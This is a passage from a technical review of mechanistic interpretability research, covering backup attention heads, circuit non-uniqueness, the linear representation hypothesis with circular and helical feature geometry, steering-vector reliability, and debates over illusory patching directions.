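Gong and colleagues used the same idea to search for backups in GPT-2 small. They measured how much ablating each head changed the model's output, first in the intact model and then after removing the three main name movers, and ranked heads by the increase in this effect. The increase combines all interactions, of any order, between the head and the removed set, and measuring it takes only two runs per candidate. The ranking's ROC-AUC, the probability that a known backup head ranks above a head that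 isn't one, was 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method based on gradients or single ablations in the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the ROC-AUC fell to about 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is damaged.

Despite the high score, only four of the eight known backups were among the top eight heads. The labels also favour the method, because Wang and colleagues had found the backups by disabling the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list of five dormant heads from measurements of the intact model alone. Their method scored 0.983 on that list, and single ablation scored 0.444.

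However, the second list shows that the intact model contains evidence about backups. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name gave 0.96 on the original labels, and ranking them by how closely their output sizes varied with those of the name movers gave 0.93. Neither ranking requires an ablation. The proof covers only each component's activation, gradient and ablation effect, and a researcher who knows what a name mover looks like can use other information as well.

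Results from other models are weaker. Across twelve tests in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the method's scores and how much each head restored after an ablation averaged 0.12. In eight other models, removing the heads the method selected did more damage than removing random ones, but a gradient method applied to the intact model did about as well on average.

Gong and colleagues set the outputs of the name movers and their backups to zero and measured a joint effect of 1.30, while the single effects summed to 0.67. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead patched in outputs from a corrupted prompt, which may carry signals of their own. The excess of 0.63 is therefore not comparable with the interactions measured by patching, even though both concern the same circuit.

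### What single patches leave undetermined

Whether single patches can reveal an interaction between two components depends partly on how the later one responds to the earlier one. In the example from Kadu and colleagues where it responds along a straight line, even a simple product term can go undetected. If the connection is a normalisation step, only polynomial terms of degree five or higher can go undetected. If it is a softmax or a sigmoid gate, no polynomial term can go undetected, because no polynomial except zero vanishes everywhere on the later component's response curve. The non-linearity that prevents effects from adding up therefore makes some interactions easier to detect.

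The shares left undetermined with straight-line connections, 30% for two components and 71% for five, come from counting coefficients. A cubic formula in two variables has 10 coefficients. Each of the two patches gives data along a line, on which a cubic has four coefficients, but the lines cross at the unpatched state and so share one value. The data therefore fix 7 of the 10 dimensions. With five components, they fix 16 of 56.

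These results assume idealised connections and unlimited, noise-free data. In the trained models that Kadu and colleagues tested, the evidence from single patches was often weak but never absent.

### Many explanations for one network

Even exhaustive testing can leave several acceptable explanations if the criteria for accepting one are loose enough. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check nearly every explanation of a given type.

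They began by deleting neurons and connections, and found 85 different sub-networks that still computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled each remaining neuron as a logic gate. On average, a sub-network had about 536 labellings that fitted its activations, partly because the same activations can be divided into "on" and "off" in different ways. For example, a neuron that computes $u + v$ takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It is an OR gate if we count 1 and 2 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only 2 as "on".

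Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, writing down two algorithms for XOR and then searching for sets of neurons that could represent each algorithm's internal variables. A set passed if the network produced the output the algorithm predicted whenever they replaced the set's activations with those from another input. Both algorithms passed, and together they could be mapped onto the neurons in 159 different ways. The test allowed only simple rules for translating activations into variables, and more flexible rules would leave even more room for rival explanations.

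As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations, each a labelled sub-network, rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. This gives some reason to hope that models with many tasks have fewer valid explanations. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid sub-networks in its last few layers.

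These counts probably overstate the disagreement, since many of the sub-networks may differ by only a connection or two. The deletion test is also lenient, because it checks only whether the remaining parts give the right output. When both signals are present in an OR network, either input alone would pass as a complete explanation. But the stricter test with replaced activations also failed to identify a single algorithm. A neuron may belong to one valid explanation and not to another, so whether it is part of "the" circuit can depend on which explanation is chosen.

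It is unclear how far this applies to language models, where nobody can list all the candidates. Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which give the same predictions. Several working explanations may be good enough for someone who only wants to predict or control a network.

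### Stating the contrast

The best answer to the objection that contributions are ill-defined is to state exactly what was compared. For example, replacing head 9.9's output with its output on a prompt with three new names, and letting later components recompute, lowers the logit difference by an average of 0.294 over 1,000 pairs of prompts. This description is specific enough that any researcher with the same model and prompts would get the same number.

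Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, turn this into a general rule that researchers should state the quantity they want to know, the interventions that define it, and the hypotheses their evidence cannot tell apart. For example, if ablating a circuit changes the model's behaviour, this establishes the effect of that ablation on the tested prompts, but not that the behaviour has a unique location. *Position* (2026) adds that researchers who make causal claims should list the assumptions behind them and test at least one. It warns against treating a high score on a validation measure as proof that the data support only one explanation.

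The reply works for the measured effect, but people often want more from a contribution. They may want shares that add up to the whole, which requires a convention such as the Shapley value. They may also want to use the number in a new context, for instance to predict what head 9.9 will do after someone has changed another head, but stating the original contrast does not justify doing so.

Kadu and colleagues check directly for such reuse in S-inhibition heads and name movers, using what they call a four-point test. The test compares the later head's effect before and after a change to the earlier head, which takes four runs. Ordinary patching supplies two of them, the unpatched run and the run with only the later head changed. In the other two, the experimenter changes the earlier head and also fixes the later head's output. Ordinary patching does not usually supply these, because it lets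 the later head recompute when the earlier one is patched.

The median interaction was only 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. So in at least one well-studied case, a head's measured effect carried over almost unchanged, as long as the experimenters fixed the head's output themselves. But the ranges measured by Aghilar and colleagues show that a head's effect can also vary several-fold when other heads change and the head is free to respond.

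Kadu and colleagues also tried to predict the test's result by fitting a cubic formula to the data from single patches. The formula's typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for assuming no interaction. Additivity nearly held here, but no one could have known that from the single patches alone.

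## Are features stored as directions?

Measuring a head's effect on the logit difference doesn't show what information the head wrote. If the linear representation hypothesis is right, the model stores features as directions in the residual stream, so adding outputs to the stream also adds feature strengths. For example, if sentiment has the direction $a$ and two heads write $2a$ and $3a$, the stream holds sentiment of strength 5.

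Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers that mentioned the hypothesis by name in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method, without testing it.

### Strong, weak and causal versions

The term "linear representation hypothesis" covers several different claims. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, the speaker recalls soon giving up on the question of whether the hypothesis is true and asking what it means instead.

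The distinction between the strong version (all features are directions) and the weak one (some are) comes from Lewis Smith's *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). A single counterexample is enough to refute the strong version, but Lee and colleagues object that nothing could refute the weak one, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the features they meant.

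The causal version comes from Park, Choe and Veitch, who studied pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". They asked whether all such pairs share a subspace, whether a linear readout can measure the concept, and whether adding a vector can change it. They showed that a suitable way of measuring angles between vectors unifies these three notions.

Lee and colleagues think it safer to keep two claims apart. One is that the model forms a linear representation. For a stream vector $x$ and a feature value $y$, this means that some matrix $W$ and constant $b$ satisfy

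$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Wx + b,\; y)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $\ell$ measures the error and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that the researcher states in advance. The other claim is that the model uses the representation, so that changing the stored value changes the output in the matching way. A linear probe, which is a linear readout fitted to recorded activations, tests only the first claim. Testing the second takes an intervention.

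In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah also distinguished between features being one-dimensional and features behaving linearly in the mathematical sense. An influential earlier definition, which Olah had helped to write, combined the two. Olah now requires only linearity, which means that the vectors of features present together add, and that a feature's vector gets longer without changing direction as the feature grows stronger. A feature could meet both conditions and still take up several dimensions.

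### Storing a feature and reading it

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate linear storage from linear access. Storage is linear if the activation is a weighted sum of fixed directions,

$$x = \sum_i z_i\, a_i$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is its direction. Access is linear if, for each feature, there is a readout vector $b_i$ whose dot product with $x$ comes close to $z_i$.

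The vector that reads a feature can point in a different direction from the one that stores it. Suppose a two-dimensional stream stores "cat" along $(1, 0)$ and "happy" along $(1, 1)$. Reading "cat" with $(1, 0)$ would also pick up "happy", but the readout $(1, -1)$ gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". So a vector that measures a feature well may be the wrong one to add to change that feature.

Even if a model stores features as directions, a linear readout may not recover them exactly. For example, a model can store three features in two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If we read each feature along its own direction, a feature active at strength 1 reads as 1 but adds −0.5 to the readings of the other two. No choice of readout vectors can remove all of this interference, because there are more features than dimensions. A ReLU removes it when only one feature is active,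 since it turns −0.5 into 0. When two features are active at strength 1, each reads as 0.5, and the ReLU leaves those readings unchanged.

Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions are needed to read features linearly. Suppose there are $m$ possible features, of which at most $k$ are active at once. If the reader can use any algorithm, about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough. If the reader must be linear, about $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough, and at least about $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$ are necessary. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed with an unrestricted reader and, apart from logarithmic factors, quadruples them with a linear one.

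The construction behind the upper bound uses directions whose dot products with one another are all below $\varepsilon/k$, so that $k$ active features can disturb a reading by at most $\varepsilon$. Random directions in a high-dimensional space can satisfy this condition, and their number can grow exponentially with the dimension. A stream could therefore hold far more features than it has dimensions and still allow linear readouts. The construction doesn't establish whether trained models store features this way.

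Their lower bound also covers readers that add a constant and apply an activation function, when the task is to decide whether a feature is present. Each neuron in an MLP layer is a reader of this kind.

### Non-linear layers can write directions

It is easy to think that a non-linear MLP layer must produce non-linear representations. The AND network shows why it need not. The layer's second matrix multiplies the neuron's activation by a fixed vector $w$, and the layer adds the result to the stream. If the stream already held $u\,a_1 + v\,a_2$, it now holds

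$$u\,a_1 + v\,a_2 + \mathrm{AND}(u,v)\,w$$

The layer computed the new feature non-linearly and stored it as a direction.

The next layer begins with a linear map, so one of its neurons can pick out the new feature with a single dot product. Garg and colleagues quote this argument from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the Anthropic paper that popularised the hypothesis. The model would need more than one step to use a feature stored in some other form. This is a reason to expect features to be stored as directions, but it doesn't prove that training always stores them that way.

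An MLP layer can also make a feature linearly accessible when it was not before. One example is exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of the binary features $u$ and $v$ is 1, and 0 otherwise. No linear readout $su + tv + c$ can compute it, because that would require $c = 0$, $s = 1$ and $t = 1$, but also $s + t = 0$. Two neurons can compute it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(u+v) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u+v-1)$, and once the layer writes the result along a direction of its own, a linear readout works.

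A network can therefore compute non-linearly and still store features as directions, but the effects of those features need not be additive. In the AND network, $u$ and $v$ are both directions, yet the entire output is an interaction between them.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

The best-known evidence for the hypothesis comes from Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on lists of moves from Othello games. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested whether linear probes could recover the state of the board from the residual stream. As Lee and colleagues recount, probes for whether a square held a black or white piece were right only 62% to 75% of the time. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or the opponent reached 99% accuracy at a middle layer.

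The difference arises because a piece's colour is the exclusive or of whether the piece is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. "Mine" means black when black is about to move and white when white is about to move, so no linear readout of these two variables can produce the colour.

If the researchers had tried only colours, they would have reported a counterexample. The result supports linear storage, but the way people test for it is weak, because a researcher who can redefine the feature after a failed probe has many chances to find a definition that works.

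Lee and colleagues list many other successes, including linear readouts of sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective, and the latitude and longitude of places. Some of this evidence is causal. When researchers increased a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, they steered its text towards the bridge. However, in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found a linear map from countries to their capitals but not from companies to their chief executives. Linear maps tended to appear for relations whose words often occur together in the training text. Braun (2025) suggests in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that adding a vector works unreliably when a single direction approximates the target behaviour poorly.

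Newer support comes from testing whether the directions are stable. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that each activation is a weighted sum of a few directions from a large fixed set. They prove that, if the inputs are varied enough, any smaller set that describes the activations exactly must use at least twice as many directions for some inputs. They then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation from a few of them, on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had a match in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Between 26% and 59% of features matched across pairs of dictionaries trained on different kinds of text, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

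These figures are evidence that the dictionaries are not arbitrary. They are weaker evidence that features are stored only as directions, because a sparse autoencoder cannot return anything else.

### Why theory covers only the last layer

Some researchers have derived linear structure from how language models work. The derivations start from the model's last step, where the logits are linear in the final stream vector. Any change to that vector that raises the logit for "queen" and lowers the one for "king" has to act along $u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}$, the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors. Training with the softmax and the usual loss then encourages related pairs of words to line up.

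This argument applies only at the last layer, where a linear map to the logits comes next. Lee and colleagues point out that researchers still cite it to justify linear methods in the middle of a network, and that experimental results don't match the theory. Probes and steering tend to work best in intermediate layers, and nobody has yet explained why. In one 28-layer model, they were most effective at layer 15 for features such as sycophancy and refusal.

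Lee and colleagues add that reports of non-linear representations come most often from the last layer. But several of the best-studied cases, including the representations of numbers and character counts described below, appear within the first few layers.

### Days and months in a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first kind, and dog breeds of the second. A circle fits neither case, because knowing one coordinate tells you a lot about the other.

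Their search grouped similar directions in sparse autoencoder dictionaries and scored each group for irreducibility. In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th, and 15th out of 1,000. Each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. They then fitted a circle to the activations at the day or month token, moved a prompt's activation to the position of a different day or month on the circle, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching in the entire activation. When they tried points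 throughout the plane in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

GPT-2 also has the circles, but it solved only 8 weekday problems and 10 month problems. A model can therefore form a shape without being able to use it for problems like these.

The interventions on the two larger models show that the plane holds information that controls the answer, but not that the model finds the answer by moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August. The model also represents the months in a circle, but it adds six to eight in ordinary base-10 arithmetic, gets 14, and then maps 14 to February. The features it uses for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, not every 12.

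There is also doubt about whether the line between two neighbouring days means anything. Olah had suggested that if a model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would be evidence for a truly continuous feature. Engels and colleagues found shifts of this kind for phrases such as "very early on Monday". Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Clock times moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather moved it about as far as clock times did.

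Gupta and colleagues then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's activation halfway to the next day along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length in a direction outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours. Later layers changed little when the activation moved slightly near a weekday, and changed faster when it moved between weekdays. This resembles the activation plateaus that Janiak and colleagues found. For this model, at least, seven separate states arranged in a circle seem a better description than a continuous ring. Weekdays are already discrete, though, so the result may not carry over to colours or dates.

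### Numbers on a helix

Addition gives clearer evidence that a model computes with a curved shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activation for a number $n$ as

$$h_n = C\,\Big[\,n,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{T},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{T},\; \dots\Big]^{\top} \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

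where $C$ is a fitted matrix. With one period, this is an ordinary helix, which goes round in a circle as it moves along a line. The period of 10 tracks the last digit, and the period of 2 tracks whether the number is even.

They tested the fit by denoising. On a prompt with a different first number, they inserted the helix's prediction for the original number and measured how much the original answer's logit rose. For comparison, they did the same with the true activation, its first nine principal components, and a fitted polynomial with nine terms. The table gives the rise at the best layer in GPT-J.

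| Task | True activation | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n + b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| $n - 23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| $n$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| $n \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Solve $x - n = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix did better than the same number of principal components, even though the components capture more of the variance by design. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, and removing the helix's dimensions hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation. So the model uses the helix to add. On the last three tasks, the helix did worse than the principal components, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the model's representation of numbers may have further structure that the helix misses.

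The MLP layers do much of the work. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices of both numbers to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLP layers turn it into logits. Building it requires something like the identity

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

which contains products, so a linear layer could not do it.

But the formula for $h_n$ is a weighted sum of nine fixed directions, the columns of $C$. The model therefore stores the cosines and sines linearly, although no single direction carries everything it uses about the number $n$. As with Othello, whether the features are stored as directions depends on whether one counts the cosines and sines or $n$ itself as the features.

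### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. The model has to track how many characters are already on the current line, although it receives only tokens. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts this count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which looks like strong evidence that the model stores the count as a single direction.

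But the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance. A linear readout can still work on a curve. On a helix, for example, a readout along the axis recovers the number perfectly and ignores the circular part. A good linear probe is therefore evidence that the number can be read linearly, but it is little evidence about the shape of what the model stores.

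When the researchers zeroed the six dimensions at an early layer, the model's predictions got worse mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count, within those six dimensions only, was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

The weights show how the model uses the curve to detect the end of a line. An attention head has to compare the current count with the width of earlier lines, which the model stores on a similar curve. The head's query and key matrices rotate one curve against the other, so that their dot product peaks when the count is slightly below the width. If both numbers were stored along a straight line, the dot product would multiply them and keep growing, without a peak at the right place. A curve also lets the model keep 150 counts distinguishable using shorter vectors. A straight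 line would need either very long vectors, which normalisation makes less useful, or very small gaps between the counts.

A later step, near the end of the network, is linear again. The model stores the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary between words that fit and words that don't then predicts line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where guessing would score 0.5.

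Sparse dictionaries represent the character curve as ten features, each active over its own range of counts. Gurnee and colleagues found these features in dictionaries of different sizes. The persistence that Peng and colleagues observed may therefore not show whether a feature is a separate direction or a piece of a curve.

### Positions stored by magnitude

The days, numbers and character counts all occupy a small linear subspace. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a case that departs further from the hypothesis. They trained gated recurrent networks to repeat up to nine symbols drawn from a set of 30. These networks process a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a single state vector forward, so the final state has to hold the whole sequence.

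The smallest networks used size to mark position. In simplified form, a network that reads "a" and then "c" stores

$$h = 1 \cdot e_a + 0.1 \cdot e_c$$

where $e_a$ and $e_c$ are the directions of the two symbols. The largest term comes out first. The network then receives its own output as input, subtracts that term, and finds the next symbol on top. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

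To test the account, they tried to change one or more symbols in the stored sequence and checked whether the network then produced exactly the intended output. One method swapped the learned linear subspace corresponding to each position, another swapped the subspace corresponding to each pair of neighbouring symbols, and the third added the difference between two symbol vectors, scaled for the position.

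| Size of state vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scaled by position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In the small networks, only the scaled intervention worked. Without the position-dependent scaling, its accuracy at size 64 fell to 21%. The search for subspaces succeeded in a small control network that solved the task without feeding its output back in, so the search method was not at fault. However, the scaled intervention also worked in large networks that have a subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network stores positions by magnitude.

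This refutes the part of the hypothesis about linear access. A linear readout for "a in first position" would need a dot product of 1 with $e_a$ and 0 with $0.1\,e_a$, which is impossible. Csordás and colleagues confirmed that linear probes could not decode the sequence. The simplified version still counts as linear storage by Garg and colleagues' definition, because each combination of symbol and position contributes a fixed vector to the sum. But it breaks Olah's rule about strength, because shrinking a vector tenfold changes which position it refers to.

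Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, and they acknowledge that the scheme suits only information that a network reads out in a fixed order. Their result refutes the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis as a claim about all neural networks, but it gives little reason to expect a large language model to encode features by magnitude.

### Does a circle count as linear?

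A common reply to the circles and helices is that each lies in a linear subspace, so the hypothesis still holds if features can have more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues accept in a footnote that their circles are non-linear only in that the low-dimensional subspace they occupy has more than one dimension. Olah regards the change as minor because most interpretability work could adapt to multi-dimensional features, whereas he thinks a failure of addition or scaling would send researchers "back to the drawing board".

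The reply that the weekdays lie in some linear subspace rules out nothing, because any seven vectors lie in a subspace of at most seven dimensions. The claim is informative only if it specifies fewer dimensions than there are vectors, such as two for the seven weekdays or six for 150 character counts.

It also loses predictions that one-dimensional features would support. If months lay along a line, the midpoint between January and July would be April. On a circle, January and July are opposite each other, and their midpoint is the centre, which represents no month. Similarly, if the days of the week lie on a circle, no single vector $v$ can mean "one day later", because adding it seven times would have to lead back to the same day, so $7v = 0$ and $v$ would be zero. A rotation can move each day to the next, and it is still a linear map that an attention head can apply, but researchers can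 no longer rely on one fixed vector to steer or measure the feature.

The weaker hypothesis keeps addition and scaling, which can be tested. If both hold, each point on a curve belongs to a ray from the origin (or from some fixed centre), distance along the ray represents the feature's strength, and the surrounding text adds its own vectors. The weekday experiments by Gupta and colleagues fit this fairly well. The researchers took tens of thousands of web excerpts ending in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six days. The preceding text moved all seven activations by roughly the same vector. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter around each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius. When a prompt was evenly split between two days, the activation usually stayed on one day's ray and moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre.

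The strong version, with one-dimensional features, is false for trained language models. A version with low-dimensional features and rules for adding and scaling them has passed the tests on transformers so far, but those tests cover only a handful of concepts, mostly ones with an obvious order. Engels and colleagues could not explain why their search found so few interpretable multi-dimensional features, and more may exist in forms nobody has thought to look for.

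The shape of a feature matters for an additive account of a model, because when the feature's values lie along a curve, the heads' vectors can add perfectly without their contributions to the value adding up. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found that each of the important heads in the first layer writes along an almost straight line, and that the curve for the character count appears only in their sum. Five heads together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads over two layers reach 0.97. For a simpler example, suppose a feature's value is an angle on a circle, and one head writes $(1, 0)$ while another writes $(0, 1)$. Alone, they would put the feature at 0 and 90 degrees. Together they put it at 45 degrees, although the two angles sum to 90.

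## What can interventions show if features are not directions?

Patching a whole component makes no assumption about how the component stores features, because it replaces the entire output. To test whether the output carries a particular feature, such as which name came first, a researcher has to change only part of it. This requires a rule for dividing the output into parts, and the usual rule assumes that features are directions or flat subspaces. An intervention along a direction can change the model's behaviour as expected even if the model does not normally use that direction. But dropping the rule is worse, because a flexible enough intervention can succeed on almost any network.

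### Three ways to change part of an activation

The simplest method is to add a steering vector. A researcher records activations on prompts that show some behaviour and on matched prompts that don't, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{x}_{+} - \bar{x}_{-}$$

The researcher then adds $\alpha v$ to the residual stream while the model generates text, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The added vector is the same for every input, whatever the activation already contains.

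Patching along a direction sets the feature to the value it had on another prompt. If $v$ has length one, $x_B$ is the current activation and $x_A$ is the activation on the other prompt, the patched activation is

$$x_B + (v \cdot x_A - v \cdot x_B)\, v$$

Everything perpendicular to $v$ stays as it was.

Distributed alignment search looks for the direction, or for a subspace of several dimensions, by training. It starts from a proposed algorithm. For the Mary and John task, this might have a single variable that records whether the right name comes first or second. The search then repeats three steps:

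1. Take two prompts, and work out what the algorithm would answer on the first if its variable had the value from the second.
2. Rotate the network's activations on both prompts with a matrix, copy a few chosen coordinates from the second to the first, and rotate back.
3. Run the rest of the network, and adjust the matrix so that the network's answer moves towards the algorithm's.

The score is the share of such swaps, on new prompts, that produce the algorithm's answer. Researchers call it interchange intervention accuracy.

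### Why steering vectors fail on some inputs

Steering vectors often work on average but do nothing, or the opposite of what was intended, on some inputs. To find out why, Braun compared 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences between matched training activations pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of activation were well separated along the steering vector.

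The average difference between training pairs can have the wrong sign for some of them. If two thirds of the pairs differ by +2 along some direction and the rest differ by −1, the average is +1, which pushes the last third the wrong way.

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) clustered a small Llama model's activations related to corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, and computed a steering vector for each cluster. These vectors pointed well away from the one computed on all the data, so that single vector was a compromise among the cluster vectors.

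Steering can also be unreliable when a feature does have its own direction, because later layers may respond non-linearly to changes along it. Adding 2 to the input of a ReLU neuron raises its output by 2 if the input was 1, but leaves the output at 0 if the input was −5. Braun's results favour the explanation that the feature has no direction of its own, since the training differences point in different directions before any later layer responds to the steering. They don't rule out a non-linear response in later layers.

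Successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction. Braun trained steering vectors for the same behaviours on seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

### A direction that works without being used

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how patching can succeed along a direction that plays no part in the network's normal computation. Their smallest example takes a number $x$, stores it in three units and outputs a weighted sum:

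$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The first unit is disconnected, so it doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero. The third carries the number.

If the current input is 1 and the other input is 5, patching the third unit correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. The activations are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$, so patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ instead adds $(2, 2, 0)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This patch also gives the correct output, although neither of the units it changes affects the output in a normal run.

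The same thing can happen inside an MLP layer. Let $d$ be a direction in the neurons' activations that $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ ignores but that differs between the prompts, and let $m$ be a dormant direction, perpendicular to $d$, that has the same value on both. Patching along an equal mixture of the two changes the layer's output by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(d \cdot x_A - d \cdot x_B)\; W_{\mathrm{out}}\, m$$

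Patching along either one alone would change nothing. The mixture works because $d$ supplies the difference between the prompts and $m$ passes it on.

The three-unit network is linear and its effects add up exactly, so non-linearity isn't the cause here. Patching along $(1,1,0)$, $(1,-1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ separately changes the output by 4, −4 and 4, which sum to the true change of 4. Patching the three units separately changes it by 0, 0 and 4, which also sum to 4. Both are correct additive decompositions, and whether $(1,1,0)$ appears to matter depends on which axes the researcher chose.

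An MLP layer has many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its input dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues ran the alignment search on the MLP layer in block 8, at the last token of the Mary and John prompts. This layer lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the names' positions, and the name movers, which read that signal. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP layer.

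Makelov and colleagues patched activations between prompts that mention the two names in opposite orders, and measured how far the logit difference fell. A fall of 100% means the two names have equal logits, and a larger fall means the model prefers the wrong name. They ran the same tests on a direction in the residual stream after block 8, where the "disconnected part" is the part that does not affect the name movers' queries.

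| Patched part | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer has a far larger effect than patching the whole layer, and most of that effect disappears when the part of the direction that $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ maps to zero is removed. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream because every earlier component's contribution at that position passes through it, so no signal can bypass the patch.

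The test prompts used different names, objects, places and sentence templates from the training prompts, so overfitting does not explain the MLP result. The search even found a direction with a stronger effect after the researchers replaced the MLP layer's weights with random matrices.

Makelov and colleagues found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, including some that could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. These directions also lost their effect without the disconnected part. They also showed that the weight edits of Meng and colleagues are close to an intervention along a single direction in layers 20 to 35. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant route through a layer, which would explain why edits succeed in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

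### Is the effect an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations vary with the input in many directions, and that a real representation can include directions that later weights ignore. On their reading, the three-unit network computes $x - x + x$ and so copies its input in two ways, one of which spreads over several units.

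They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because it rejects the third unit, which everyone agrees carries the number. The direction $(0,0,1)$ is partly disconnected, and removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the full effect.

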